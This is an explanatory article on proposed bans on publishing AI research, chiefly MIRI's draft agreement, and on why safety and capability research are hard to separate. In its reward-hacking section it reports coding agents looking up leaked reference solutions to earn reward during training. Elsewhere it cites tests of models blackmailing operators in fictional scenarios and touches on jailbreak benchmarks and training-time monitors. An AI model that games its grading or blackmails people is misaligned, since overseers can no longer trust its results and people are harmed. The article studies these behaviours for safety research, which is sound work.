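# Publication bans on AI research and what they would mean for AI safety work

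## What would a ban on publishing AI research forbid?

A publication ban on AI research is a law against sharing certain findings about artificial intelligence, whether or not it also forbids the research itself. Advocates of a ban expect advanced AI to lead to catastrophe, and they want to slow or stop the discovery of methods that make AI more capable. But safety researchers often study the same models with the same tools as capability researchers, so a ban on publishing capability results could also stop some safety researchers from publishing.

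In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has warned about advanced AI for many years, published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It is a full draft agreement between states, with a commentary on every article. Scher and colleagues do not expect governments to sign it soon because, they write, the political will is missing. They offer it as an end goal for negotiators to work towards.

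### How AI models get their abilities

A modern AI model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights or parameters, that determine how it turns an input into an output. The largest models have hundreds of billions or even trillions of weights. In the long first phase of training, called pre-training, developers start with random weights and run the model over an enormous body of text, having it predict each next fragment. After every batch of text, a procedure called gradient descent calculates which small change to each weight would have improved the predictions, and makes that change.

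Post-training then turns a text predictor into a model that answers questions or writes software. Much of it uses reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a person or a program scores the attempts, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Inference means running a finished model without changing its weights.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). A common rule of thumb estimates pre-training compute as six times the number of parameters times the number of text fragments, so a model with 10 billion parameters and 15 trillion fragments of text takes about 9 × 10^23 FLOP. By 2025, an estimated 30 models had been trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, according to MIRI's *Summary* of its draft agreement, and GPT-4 was the first.

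Training a model with more compute generally makes it more capable, and so does using better methods. A new network design, an improved version of gradient descent or a cleaner set of training data can bring a model to the same level of capability with fewer operations. Researchers call this algorithmic progress.

Capability research is meant to make AI systems do more, or do the same with less computation, while safety research is meant to make them behave as intended, or to detect when they do not. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a trained model, usually counts as safety research. Interpretability researchers want to know why a model produced a given answer and how it might act in situations unlike its training, and they cannot learn either just by looking at the model's weights. They can sometimes find and activate features inside a model that correspond to particular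 inputs or outputs, as Scher and colleagues note, but most of the model's inner workings are still not understood.

All these labels classify research by its purpose, which may be quite different from its effects. When safety work happens to make AI more capable, the gain is called a capability externality.

### The proposal in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI brought the research ban to a wide public with their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025. They argue that humanity will die out if anyone uses anything like present techniques to build artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. They want a worldwide halt that covers research into better algorithms as well as the hardware used to train the models.

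Yudkowsky and Soares defend the research part in *Why a research ban?*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They start with a 2017 paper describing an algorithm that made it practical to train useful AI on specialised commercial chips, which set off the boom in language models. Governments can find and watch large stocks of these chips. If another such paper made it possible to train powerful AI on ordinary consumer hardware, governments would have to watch everybody, and the controls would be harsher and would fail sooner.

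They concede that no law can stop scientists from thinking about efficient algorithms in private, and that some might set up an underground network to share results. But they guess that making it illegal to publish clever new algorithms would deter "perhaps 99.9 percent of people and nearly all corporations". Police and intelligence agencies would deal with the rest, who would also lose most of their academic funding.

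Yudkowsky and Soares offer no data for the 99.9 percent figure, which is best read as "almost everyone". Their underlying claim, that most researchers want legal jobs and companies with shareholders do not invest billions in crimes, is more modest and fairly plausible. It is less clear how much a high deterrence rate would achieve. On the same page, they write that AI might be one breakthrough away from doing AI research by itself, or five. Removing nearly all researchers would slow progress enormously if it depends on the steady work of thousands of people, but the few who remain would matter a great deal if it takes only one more idea.

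### Article VIII: which research, and which acts

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues puts the book's demand into legal text, built around a coalition led by the United States and China. Article IV prohibits training runs above 10^24 FLOP, requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24, and allows smaller runs without permission. The limit is deliberately low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Article V requires every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors, about $500,000 worth in 2025, to be moved into monitored facilities.

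Article VIII then defines Restricted Research. It covers machine learning and every other approach to AI, but only work that would "materially advance toward ASI" or undermine verification of the agreement. The text lists four kinds:

- improvements to methods for training general-purpose AI that would significantly raise capabilities toward superintelligence, or dramatically reduce the computation needed to get there;
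- methods for distributed training that would let someone develop ASI outside monitored facilities, or methods designed to evade the compute limits;
- advances in the fabrication of AI chips or their components;
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

The text introduces the list with "includes", so it is open to additions. A Research Controls division, part of the technical body that would run the agreement from day to day, sorts everything on the list into Controlled Research and Banned Research. States must monitor Controlled Research and make it available for the division's review. They must not conduct Banned Research, and must prevent anyone in their territory from conducting it. The text doesn't specify which of the four kinds belongs in which class. The division can also change the boundaries. When delay would be a security risk, the head of the technical body can change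 them alone for thirty days, after which the United States and China have to agree.

The publication ban is in paragraph 4. States must not "assist, encourage, or share" Banned Research, and the examples cover funding, procuring, hosting, supervising, teaching, publishing, providing controlled tools or chips, and facilitating collaboration. A lecture on a banned training method would break the rule, as would a journal article. Scher and colleagues made the list long to catch projects that split their work across borders, as when a company in one country hires someone in a second who operates chips in a third. They also suggest that governments start domestically by restricting the publication and funding of research, since most researchers want to obey the law and keep their jobs.

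Paragraph 4 applies only to Banned Research. As Article VIII is worded, researchers doing Controlled Research would have to let the division see their work and could then publish it like anyone else. Article IX makes this slightly less clear, because it calls for each state to set penalties that deter Restricted Research in general, which includes Controlled Research. A lawyer would want the two articles reconciled before anyone signed.

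Research on narrow applications, such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery, materials, climate models or robots for specific tasks, is "permitted and encouraged" so long as it does not advance general cognitive capabilities.

An earlier version, *Article VIII* on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, had five categories and no clause for narrow applications. It restricted any improvement, however small, to the methods behind frontier models that would raise their capabilities or make AI more efficient to develop, deploy or use. It also restricted any research into AI paradigms beyond machine learning. Under that text, an interpretability finding that made a frontier model five percent cheaper to run could have counted. A five percent saving would not meet the threshold in the November 2025 text, which is a "significant" rise in capability or a "dramatic" fall in computation.

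The commentary still describes a somewhat broader ban than the article's narrower wording. Scher and colleagues write that the ban would need to cover all research that might make AI more efficient to train or more capable, including algorithms for pre-training, post-training and inference. They hope the restriction can be narrow, with negligible damage outside AI, "even if it must be somewhat broad within AI". Researchers whose work falls near the line would find reassurance in the article but little in the commentary. The details are unsettled, and the drafters leave many of them to annexes that nobody has written.

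### How anyone would check

Article IX leaves enforcement to national agencies. Each state sets up an agency, or empowers an existing one, to keep in touch with researchers in areas next to the restricted ones, explain where the boundaries lie, and impose penalties. The agency also maintains a secure channel so that anyone who accidentally discovers a restricted result can report it and help contain it.

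There would also be international checks. American and Chinese officials could interview people who work on topics close to the restricted ones or used to work on restricted topics, track their employment, and place auditors inside high-risk organisations such as former AI companies. Article X provides protection and asylum for whistleblowers. Inspectors would also compare each monitored training run with a whitelist of approved techniques, on the reasoning that an unfamiliar technique is evidence of restricted research.

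Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because few people matter to frontier AI development. They estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier development, and that about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences. People with at least basic technical knowledge of AI number in the millions or tens of millions. The 99.9 percent guess leaves out one person in a thousand. That is five of the companies' technical staff, few enough for an intelligence service to follow, but 70 of the conference-goers and 10,000 of every ten million people with basic knowledge.

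Large secret projects would probably be discovered because they need many researchers and chips. Scher and colleagues are less confident about small projects, since an attempt at a different kind of machine intelligence might need only a few researchers and commonly available hardware. They describe checking compliance with a research ban as a complex and sensitive task that would need continual revision. Their counts of researchers also include only humans. They write that once a model can substantially automate AI development, governments would have to control inference as well as training, which would require more invasive measures than those in the draft.

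### Why a limit on compute is not enough

Scher and colleagues call restricting research "controversial and normally a bad idea", but they propose it because a limit on training compute can't hold AI capability down if methods keep improving. They cite Anson Ho and colleagues' *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which estimates that the compute needed to train a model to a given level of capability falls about threefold each year.

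Suppose 10^24 FLOP is exactly the right limit on the day the agreement begins. To hold capability at the same level *t* years later, the limit would have to fall to 10^24 / 3^*t*. After five years the divisor is 243 and the limit is about 4 × 10^21 FLOP, which is below the level at which the draft starts to monitor training. The last column of the table uses Scher and colleagues' figure that 16 H100s, the most anyone may keep outside a monitored facility, need two years to perform 10^24 operations.

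| Years after the start | Limit that holds capability constant (FLOP) | Time to reach it on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 2 years |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^23 | 8 months |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 81 days |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^22 | 27 days |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10^21 | 3 days |

The limit on unmonitored chips would have to shrink at the same rate. MIRI estimates that an H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware. If the limit started at 16 H100s and was divided by three every year, it would fall to the capacity of a single ordinary PC after three and a half to four and a half years. From then on, inspectors would have to monitor home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that this is possible and think it would be wrong even if it were.

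The threefold rate may be much too low. In December 2025 MIRI's technical governance team, which wrote the draft agreement, published an analysis titled "Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year". Catch-up progress is the fall in the training compute needed to match an earlier model's ability, which a limit of this kind has to track. At 60-fold a year, the limit would have to drop from 10^24 to 10^22 FLOP in under fourteen months, and the permitted cluster would shrink to a home computer in about a year. The two estimates differ twenty-fold, so a government could not usefully predict from them how long a limit on compute alone would last.

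Neither estimate is about the price of using a model. That price falls for separate reasons, including cheaper chips, competition between providers and better inference software, so a steep drop is weak evidence about how much compute a new training run requires.

Another reason for caution about both rates is that they describe years in which researchers could test their ideas on ever larger clusters. A cap of 10^24 FLOP would take those clusters away, which might slow algorithmic progress even if research stayed legal. Scher and colleagues do not estimate the size of this effect, and without an estimate nobody can say how much of the slowdown would come from the research ban itself.

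They have two other arguments, which depend less on the average rate. The first is that progress comes in jumps. Ho and colleagues credit the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, with a 7.2-fold saving in compute by itself, nearly two years' worth of progress at the threefold rate. Governments would have time to adjust their limits if the compute needed fell steadily, but might not if it fell suddenly. The second is that some approach other than deep learning might work with far less computation, in which case limits on chips would barely affect it.

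Economic modelling suggests a similar weakness from the hardware side. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two rival countries that have agreed to pause frontier AI and can each monitor the other at a cost. As compute grows during the pause, a country that cheats needs less time to reach the frozen frontier, and its rival has less time to respond. In one worked example, cooperation holds through month 18.9. It holds through month 31.8 if the cost of monitoring is halved, or through month 25.5 if both sides instead carry out safety research in step and can verify it. The model is illustrative, not a forecast, and the only growth it includes is in compute. Better algorithms would also shorten the time to the frontier, which is an argument for restricting them, but the gain from safety research is a reason to be careful about what else the restriction stops.

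### Does the ban cover safety research?

*Some of the ways the IABIED plan can backfire* (the initials are those of the book) appeared on 22 September 2025 on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers discuss their work. It addresses readers who put the chance of an existential disaster somewhere between 10 and 90 percent. Unlike people who think disaster is nearly certain, these readers have to worry that a remedy could make things worse. The post lists three ways a ban might do so: it might let an underground laboratory win, set off a last sprint among the companies before it takes effect, or damage safety research, which is hard to separate from capability work.

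In the third point, the contributor asks whether the publication ban would cover safety research that might also advance capabilities. There was reason to suspect it would, because in 2023 Soares had encouraged interpretability researchers to keep such findings private. The contributor connects this worry to the first one. If an underground laboratory won the race, it might not know about the latest safety advances, because nobody had been free to publish them.

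The fullest reply, in the comment thread under *Some of the ways the IABIED plan can backfire*, came from a commenter who wrote as part of MIRI. This person expected secrecy by default mostly for work on architecture, algorithms and hardware. Other research could stay open, though in "scarier worlds" a government might want to classify more. On this view, some safety research would be classified, and people with clearance would continue it. The commenter pointed to the large body of classified science that already exists around the military, and expected that getting to work on "the classified parts of AI safety" would be about as hard as qualifying for a job at Los Alamos, the American nuclear weapons laboratory. But this was one person's forum comment, written two months before the draft agreement appeared.

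The draft agreement has no exemption for safety research, and Article VIII does not mention it. Article VIII restricts research based on its effect on AI capabilities or verification, regardless of the researcher's purpose. A safety finding that leaves general capabilities unchanged is therefore allowed. A finding that significantly improves the training of general-purpose models is Restricted Research, and if the Research Controls division classes it as Banned, paragraph 4 forbids publishing or teaching it. The permission for narrow applications helps little, since safety researchers mostly study general-purpose models. Article IX's provision for reporting and containing inadvertent discoveries fits their situation best, but its aim is to stop the finding from spreading.

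The document does mention safety work in Article IV, which allows the technical body to authorise carve-outs from the training limits for "safety evaluations", alongside self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that its head considers safe. A carve-out could permit a supervised run above 10^24 FLOP, or create a presumption of approval for a run between 10^22 and 10^24. Carve-outs are discretionary, either the United States or China can veto them, and they do not change the rules on publishing. The whitelist could also hinder safety work, because a team that invented a safer way to train a model could not use it in a run above 10^22 FLOP until the technical body had approved the technique.

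Article XIII provides for the technical body's own officials to test new models. The body may share detailed information with states or the public if its head judges that this may be necessary to reduce the chance of human extinction, but this gives outside safety researchers no right to the results.

The remaining passages are aims and recommendations. Scher and colleagues list a strong alignment research field with "a years-long track record" of solving problems as one possible condition for lifting the restrictions. Alignment is the effort to give AI systems the goals their makers intend. The steps they recommend for today include funding safety research and recruiting people into it. In their staged plan, countries support international safety research from the first stage. In the fifth, with the agreement in force, the world directs its capacity to alignment and the other obstacles to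 building superintelligence safely. The agreement thus relies on safety researchers to end it, but has no rule that protects their freedom to publish.

MIRI's later documents have not added one. Its *Summary* of May 2026 describes the carve-out in Article IV as covering training for "narrow safety or medical purposes", which is somewhat wider than safety evaluations but still concerns training. In June 2026, MIRI's technical governance team presented *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* at a workshop of ICML, a leading machine learning conference. The paper is early work on how governments could check compliance with a research ban, and it does not specify which research they should prohibit.

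## Why is it hard to separate safety research from capability research?

The draft agreement sorts research by its effect on AI capabilities, so somebody has to judge what effect each piece of research will have. This is often hard for safety research, as Soares admits. In *Request: stop advancing AI capabilities* (2023), he asked people to stop pushing the frontier of AI "directly and purposefully for its own sake". He did not ask the same of alignment researchers who sometimes advance capabilities as a side effect, and he wrote in the comments that plenty of alignment research is potentially entangled with capability research.

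Safety research is hard to separate from capability research for three main reasons. First, a model that does what its users want is more useful to them. Second, researchers need much the same understanding of neural networks to make a model safe as to make it more capable. Third, once a method is public, anyone can use it, whatever its inventor intended.

### Control is an ability

A coding assistant is worth paying for only if it writes the program its user asked for, so much of alignment is also product quality. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a report on how AI might go from human level to far beyond it, argues that alignment problems in more advanced systems may hold capabilities back, because nobody can make good use of an uncontrollable system for automated research. Safety researchers who solved those problems would also make faster progress possible.

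Research on making models obedient overlaps with capability research much more than other safety work does. Safety researchers also want a model to refuse to help with a nerve agent, and to keep to its rules when a user tries to trick it. Training a model to refuse more dangerous requests doesn't enable it to do anything new. Companies still pay for this work because a chatbot that embarrasses its owner is hard to sell, so it can bring money into the industry without making any particular model more capable.

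### One tech tree

In strategy games, a tech tree is a chart showing which inventions a player needs before others. During a 2023 debate about publishing interpretability findings, one participant argued that alignment and capabilities are "all one tech tree". On this view, understanding a neural network better helps people both align it and make it more capable, in rough proportion, and nobody can tell in advance which insights will help one more than the other. Quantum mechanics is similar, since the same physics underlies both bombs and reactors.

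The same participant imagined a tool that shows so clearly how AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, chooses its moves that a programmer could write the algorithm by hand and do without the network. Such a tool would probably have large capability externalities. The interpretability tools of 2023 were much weaker, which made them fairly safe to publish but also not much help with alignment. If this is right, the externalities of interpretability should grow as the field succeeds.

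Others replied that improving how models train is difficult and that very many people are already working on it, so researchers who aren't trying to do it will seldom succeed. That seems right for typical findings but is less reassuring for exceptional ones. Richard Ngo (2024), in *Defining alignment research*, points out that great discoveries often matter far outside the field where they began. Physicists who studied the motions of the stars found laws that also apply to everything on Earth. Ngo expects big breakthroughs in understanding neural networks to be useful in many ways too, and under a ban, those would be the most important findings to classify correctly.

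Still, the tech-tree argument is about research that explains how networks learn, and a lot of safety research doesn't do that. Testing whether a model will blackmail its operator requires very little of this theory, and a rival company would learn little from the test about how to train a better model.

### Anyone can use a published method

Ngo lists several methods from safety research that have raised capabilities or plausibly will. Scalable oversight is meant to help people supervise AI systems whose work they can't easily check. In one study, AI critics found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that people had rated flawless, and a company can use critics like these to make better training data. Techniques for getting a model to report everything it has learned might extract hidden knowledge about protein folding from AlphaFold, DeepMind's protein model. Interpretability researchers'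 methods for steering a model from inside could also draw more capable behaviour out of it. MIRI thought that even its highly theoretical research might advance AI, so it kept some of it secret.

Alignment research can also be used in ways its inventors did not intend. *Position: The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) warns that governments could use alignment methods to control what models tell people. According to *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025), techniques that give people fine control over a model's behaviour may also help malicious people, though how much they would help is an empirical question. It recommends that alignment papers include a short assessment of such risks. Both papers support continuing alignment research.

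However, neither of these harms is a capability externality. A censor needs a more compliant model, not a more capable one, and Article VIII of the draft agreement would not address that. So "dual-use", a common label for research that can do both good and harm, covers much more than a ban on capability research would.

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Most of Ngo's examples are predictions. The one with a long record is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which came out of safety research and then became a standard part of making chatbots. In its usual form it has four steps:

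1. The model writes two or more answers to the same prompt.
2. A person picks the better answer.
3. Developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict such choices. It gives each answer a number *r*, and the predicted chance that people prefer answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). If A's number is higher by 1, the predicted chance is 73 percent.
4. Reinforcement learning adjusts the original model so that it writes answers with higher numbers.

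People have to compare only a limited number of answers, because the reward model can then score as many more as the training run needs.

Paul Christiano, who led much of the early work on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) at OpenAI, tells its history in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). By 2015 he believed that the simplest plausible way to align AI was to have people rate a model's actions by their likely consequences, and to train the model towards the ones they rated highly. He expected simple versions to run into trouble, because people find consequences hard to judge and a model might behave well until it was too late to correct it. But most researchers he talked to were not interested in these deeper problems, because they thought that training on expensive human judgements was impractical. He worked on RLHF partly to show them that it could be done,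 so that they would start working on the deeper problems.

Christiano began full-time at OpenAI in 2017. He considered using feedback from a program, but his manager, Dario Amodei, convinced him to use human judges from the start, and the project was surprisingly successful. A prototype with language models that year did not look promising enough to scale up. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving started a larger team, which completed its first RLHF project with language models in 2019. Irving later left for DeepMind, and Christiano took over and polished the method until it seemed ready for products. Some of the team, eventually under Ryan Lowe, began putting it into production. Christiano left at the start of 2021 to return to theory.

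OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, and within about two months analysts were calling its user base the fastest-growing on record. Christiano published his defence in January 2023. He argued that safety researchers are few, are not trying to speed AI up, and work in a field where each extra person adds less, so their accidental contribution to capabilities should be a small part of the total. He also thought that other people would have developed RLHF once it mattered commercially. Holding it back might have been harmful, because people would have underestimated AI for longer and then caught up more abruptly. In his view, RLHF also helped alignment research, since more ambitious proposals use the same ingredients and researchers learn from seeing a basic method fail.

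He guessed, "wildly" in his own word, that his work on RLHF and early language models from 2017 to 2020 had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent during those years and brought powerful AI closer by a few days. The two guesses are consistent, since 0.3 percent of four years is a little over four days.

His main critic in the comment thread thought the effect was far larger. The critic argued that RLHF was the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and its predecessor GPT-3, and that ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft, which had the same effect as about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities. The critic also thought it was not obvious that others would have done the same work soon, because the only other capability-focused laboratory with RLHF was Anthropic, where many of the same people worked.

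Christiano replied that ChatGPT succeeded because it was easy to talk to and easy to access, when the public had not yet noticed how good language models had become. He thought a model trained to imitate good conversations would have done about as well. Once it was clear that the critic was counting total AI investment of $200 billion to $500 billion, Christiano accepted that ChatGPT might have added 2 to 5 percent. He estimated that releasing ChatGPT sped up progress by one to four weeks in total, while the critic estimated eight to sixteen. The critic had attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF, so by the critic's estimates RLHF sped up progress by at least four to eight weeks.

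There was no controlled experiment to settle this, only two rough comparisons. The first was between two successive versions of GPT-3.5, one that OpenAI trained to imitate highly rated answers and the next trained with full RLHF. Christiano saw a modest difference between them, while another commenter found ChatGPT clearly better at dialogue than the imitation-trained version. But OpenAI might have changed other things at the same time. The second comparison was with Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, which became notorious for hostile replies in early 2023. One outsider guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, and the critic considered it commercially unviable. Others answered that Microsoft had trained it badly, since it repeated itself in ways that earlier models without RLHF did not.

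RLHF probably helped most with avoiding bad answers, and this probably mattered a great deal to companies worried about their reputations. The estimates of how much it sped things up, whether days or months, are still guesses by people who had already taken sides. The case also shows how hard Article VIII would be to apply. A reviewer of the first paper in 2017 would have had to foresee a chat product five years away and the rush of investment that followed it. And if Christiano is right that RLHF mainly made models more useful without adding much to their dangerous abilities, the reviewer might have correctly judged that it did not "significantly" raise capabilities and still have approved a paper that sped up the industry.

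### Stopping models from gaming their grading

A more recent example is work on preventing reward hacking, which is when a model earns a high score by exploiting a flaw in the grading instead of doing the task. Safety researchers worry about models that learn to satisfy a grader rather than the people they are meant to serve. Companies that train coding agents (models that write and test software on their own) have a commercial reason to worry about the same thing.

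*Maco-RL* (2026), a paper on training agents on many kinds of task at once, reports that agents in one early training run looked up reference solutions left in build folders, archives and caches. They did so in 12.33 percent of all attempts on one set of coding tasks and in 42.84 percent of the attempts that earned a reward, so the run was reinforcing cheating. The researchers removed the leaks they had found and protected the test files. On other tasks, an AI grader had been too lenient with invalid commands, which contributed to repeated collapses in the agents' reward. After the researchers made the checks stricter, training stayed stable.

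*The Verification Horizon* (2026) argues that removing known leaks is not enough, because agents discover new shortcuts as they improve. The researchers drew on safety research about reward hacking to explain the problem, and they added a second AI model that watches how a coding agent arrives at its answer during training. This monitor is both a safety measure and a capability measure, because it is meant to make the agent solve problems honestly, and an agent that does so is a better programmer.

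Capability research also reduces reward hacking. *SpecBench* (2026) compares coding agents' performance on visible and hidden tests of the same program. Nearly all of them do well on the visible tests, but weaker models do much worse on the hidden ones. The gap is smaller for stronger models, though even the strongest have one. A safety researcher could reasonably study the gap that remains and leave the rest to ordinary progress, but that work would probably still make coding agents better.

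### Drawing the line by question or by measurement

Ngo thinks the label "alignment research" is still useful, but he would define it by the questions researchers ask rather than the effects of their work. By his definition, alignment researchers study a model's worst possible behaviour or its internal thinking, while capability researchers improve its average behaviour by whatever works. He puts scaling up models at the capability end of a spectrum and the mathematical theory of agents at the alignment end, with RLHF and mechanistic interpretability in between. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) similarly contrasts mainstream researchers, who have to show what a system can do, with alignment researchers, who have to show what nobody can make it do. Alignment researchers therefore learn more from the 0.1 percent of cases that failed than from a score of 99.9 percent.

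This helps researchers decide where to look, but it does not show a regulator what effect the work will have. A commenter under *Request* suggested separating safety research from capability research by measurement. Researchers would measure a model's general capabilities and its score on a safety test, apply the new method, and see which changes. The commenter said that in various areas of safety research this shows no side effect on general capabilities at all.

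The largest attempt to measure the overlap, *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), compares many models with each other instead of one model before and after a change. It tests whether popular safety benchmarks, the standard tests on which researchers compare models, measure anything different from general ability. If they do not, a company can train a bigger model, watch its "safety" scores rise and announce progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing. They are also sceptical of verbal distinctions between safety and capabilities. For most areas of safety, they list plausible arguments that the area differs from capabilities, including the contrast between worst and average cases, beside equally plausible arguments that it does not, and then look at the data.

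They gathered the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as school mathematics, medical questions and common sense. They rescaled each benchmark so that its scores had a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Then they used principal component analysis, a statistical method, to find the weighted sum of benchmark scores that varied most between models. This sum is a model's capabilities score. It accounted for 70.8 percent of the variation across the 12 benchmarks for the chat models, and 78.3 percent for 27 base models, which had only been through pre-training.

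Next they ranked the models by capabilities score and by each safety benchmark, scoring every benchmark so that higher means safer. They compared each safety ranking with the capabilities ranking using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 if the rankings are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and near 0 if they are unrelated.

A small invented example shows the arithmetic, with five models, two capability tests and two safety tests.

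| Model | Knowledge | Maths | Capabilities score | Truthfulness | Jailbreaks resisted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 10 | −2.12 | 35 | 70 |
| B | 50 | 30 | −0.50 | 30 | 50 |
| C | 60 | 30 | 0.00 | 50 | 80 |
| D | 70 | 30 | 0.50 | 55 | 40 |
| E | 80 | 50 | 2.12 | 70 | 60 |

The knowledge scores have a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 14.1, so model E's score of 80 becomes (80 − 60) / 14.1 = 1.41. Its maths score of 50 becomes (50 − 30) / 12.6 = 1.58. Principal component analysis always gives two positively correlated tests the same weight, 0.707, so E's capabilities score is 0.707 × (1.41 + 1.58), or 2.12.

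Spearman's correlation is 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)), where *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks and *n* is the number of models. Only A and B swap places on truthfulness, so Σ*d*² is 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12/120 = 0.90. The truthfulness test is therefore mostly another capability test. On jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules, Σ*d*² is 26 and the correlation is −0.30. The more capable models are no safer on this test, and perhaps slightly less safe.

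### What *Safetywashing* found

Ren and colleagues treat a correlation below 0.40 as low. For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of about 0.68 with each other. The table gives selected results for chat models. Its last column shows the correlation between each safety benchmark and training compute.

| What the benchmark tests | Benchmark | Correlation with capabilities | Correlation with compute |
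|---|---|---|---|
| Questions on long texts, used in oversight research | QuALITY | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Knowledge of everyday morality | ETHICS | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Older trick questions about language | ANLI | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Graduate science questions, used in oversight research | GPQA | 0.78 | 0.77 |
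| Discrimination in decisions about people | Discrim-Eval | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| Social stereotypes | CrowS-Pairs | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| Resisting jailbreaks written by people | Human Jailbreaks | −0.31 | −0.15 |
| Resisting jailbreaks written by an AI | TAP | −0.43 | −0.23 |
| Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text games | MACHIAVELLI | −0.50 | −0.32 |
| Not just repeating the user's opinion | Sycophancy | −0.67 | −0.67 |
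| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −0.88 | −0.91 |

Around half of the benchmarks examined were highly correlated with capabilities. Some of these correlations are unsurprising. QuALITY and GPQA are exams, and safety researchers use them because they need questions that are hard to check. The result for biological weapons is close to true by definition, since a model that knows more biology also knows more dangerous biology.

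Resisting trick questions and resisting jailbreaks are both forms of robustness against an adversary, and the worst-case argument applies equally to both, yet resistance to trick questions rises with capabilities and resistance to jailbreaks does not. This counts against using the worst-case criterion alone, although Ngo could fairly answer that jailbreaks are much closer to what he has in mind. Tests of instruction-following show how far control depends on capabilities. The correlation with capabilities is 0.58 for simple instructions such as a word limit, 0.42 for basic rules, and only 0.16 for the same kind of rules when a user tries to get the model to break them. More capable models are better at doing what people ask, but not much better at keeping to a rule when someone tries to talk them out of it.

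The choice of formula can matter as much as the choice of subject. A model is well calibrated if it is right 70 percent of the time when it is 70 percent confident. One common measure of this, the Brier score, had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy across the language models, while another, root-mean-square calibration error, had a correlation of only 0.20. They differ because the Brier score adds a term to the calibration error, and this term shrinks as accuracy rises. Suppose one model is always 90 percent confident and right 90 percent of the time, and another is always 60 percent confident and right 60 percent of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the added term is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for the first model and 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 for the second. Lower scores are better, so the more accurate model appears better calibrated.

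Ren and colleagues recommend that anyone who publishes a safety benchmark report its correlation with capabilities, and that researchers design new benchmarks to keep this correlation low. In a companion post, *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, they advise safety researchers to focus on problems that scale alone will not solve and leave the rest to capability researchers. This is sensible advice about priorities with or without a ban.

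### From models to papers

A correlation across models is weak evidence about the effect of a single paper. The result for TruthfulQA is evidence that more capable models avoid more misconceptions. A capability externality would be an effect in the opposite direction, of safety research on capabilities, and a researcher could teach a model to avoid misconceptions without making it any better at mathematics. A low correlation doesn't guarantee that a paper is harmless either, because a paper about jailbreaks could contain a training trick that saves computation on everything else.

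The before-and-after test is better for this purpose. If a new method raises the jailbreaks resisted by model C in the example from 80 to 95 and leaves its other scores alone, the method has no measurable externality for that model. If C's maths score also goes from 30 to 40, its capabilities score rises from 0 to 0.56, which puts it above model D. But the test measures only the method's effects when its inventors tried it. It could not have detected the investment that followed ChatGPT, or the effects of a later researcher combining the method with something else.

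The data also have limits. Half of the 26 chat models belonged to two families, Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama, and models from one family have a lot in common. *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* acknowledges that correlations can change as models improve. TruthfulQA appeared to track scale less closely among weaker models, and the paper suggests sycophancy may follow the same pattern. Most importantly for a publication ban, the study by Ren and colleagues doesn't cover the kind of safety research that people most often worry about. They left out transparency, the area that includes interpretability, because it had no well-established benchmarks.

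Later studies support the broad finding that some kinds of safety are separate from capability, but they also show that the individual numbers are unstable. *PropensityBench* (2025) measures how inclined models are to use dangerous capabilities in areas such as cybersecurity. It found a correlation of only about 0.10 between a model's safety and its rating on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers.

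Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, tested up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. They measured capability with two exams, one of them GPQA, which Ren and colleagues had examined as a safety benchmark. Capability had a correlation of 0.60 with success at ordinary customer-service tasks, −0.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios, and 0.08 with resistance to jailbreaks. When they extended the comparison to 40 models, the last two correlations became −0.16 and 0.34, but both changes could be due to chance.

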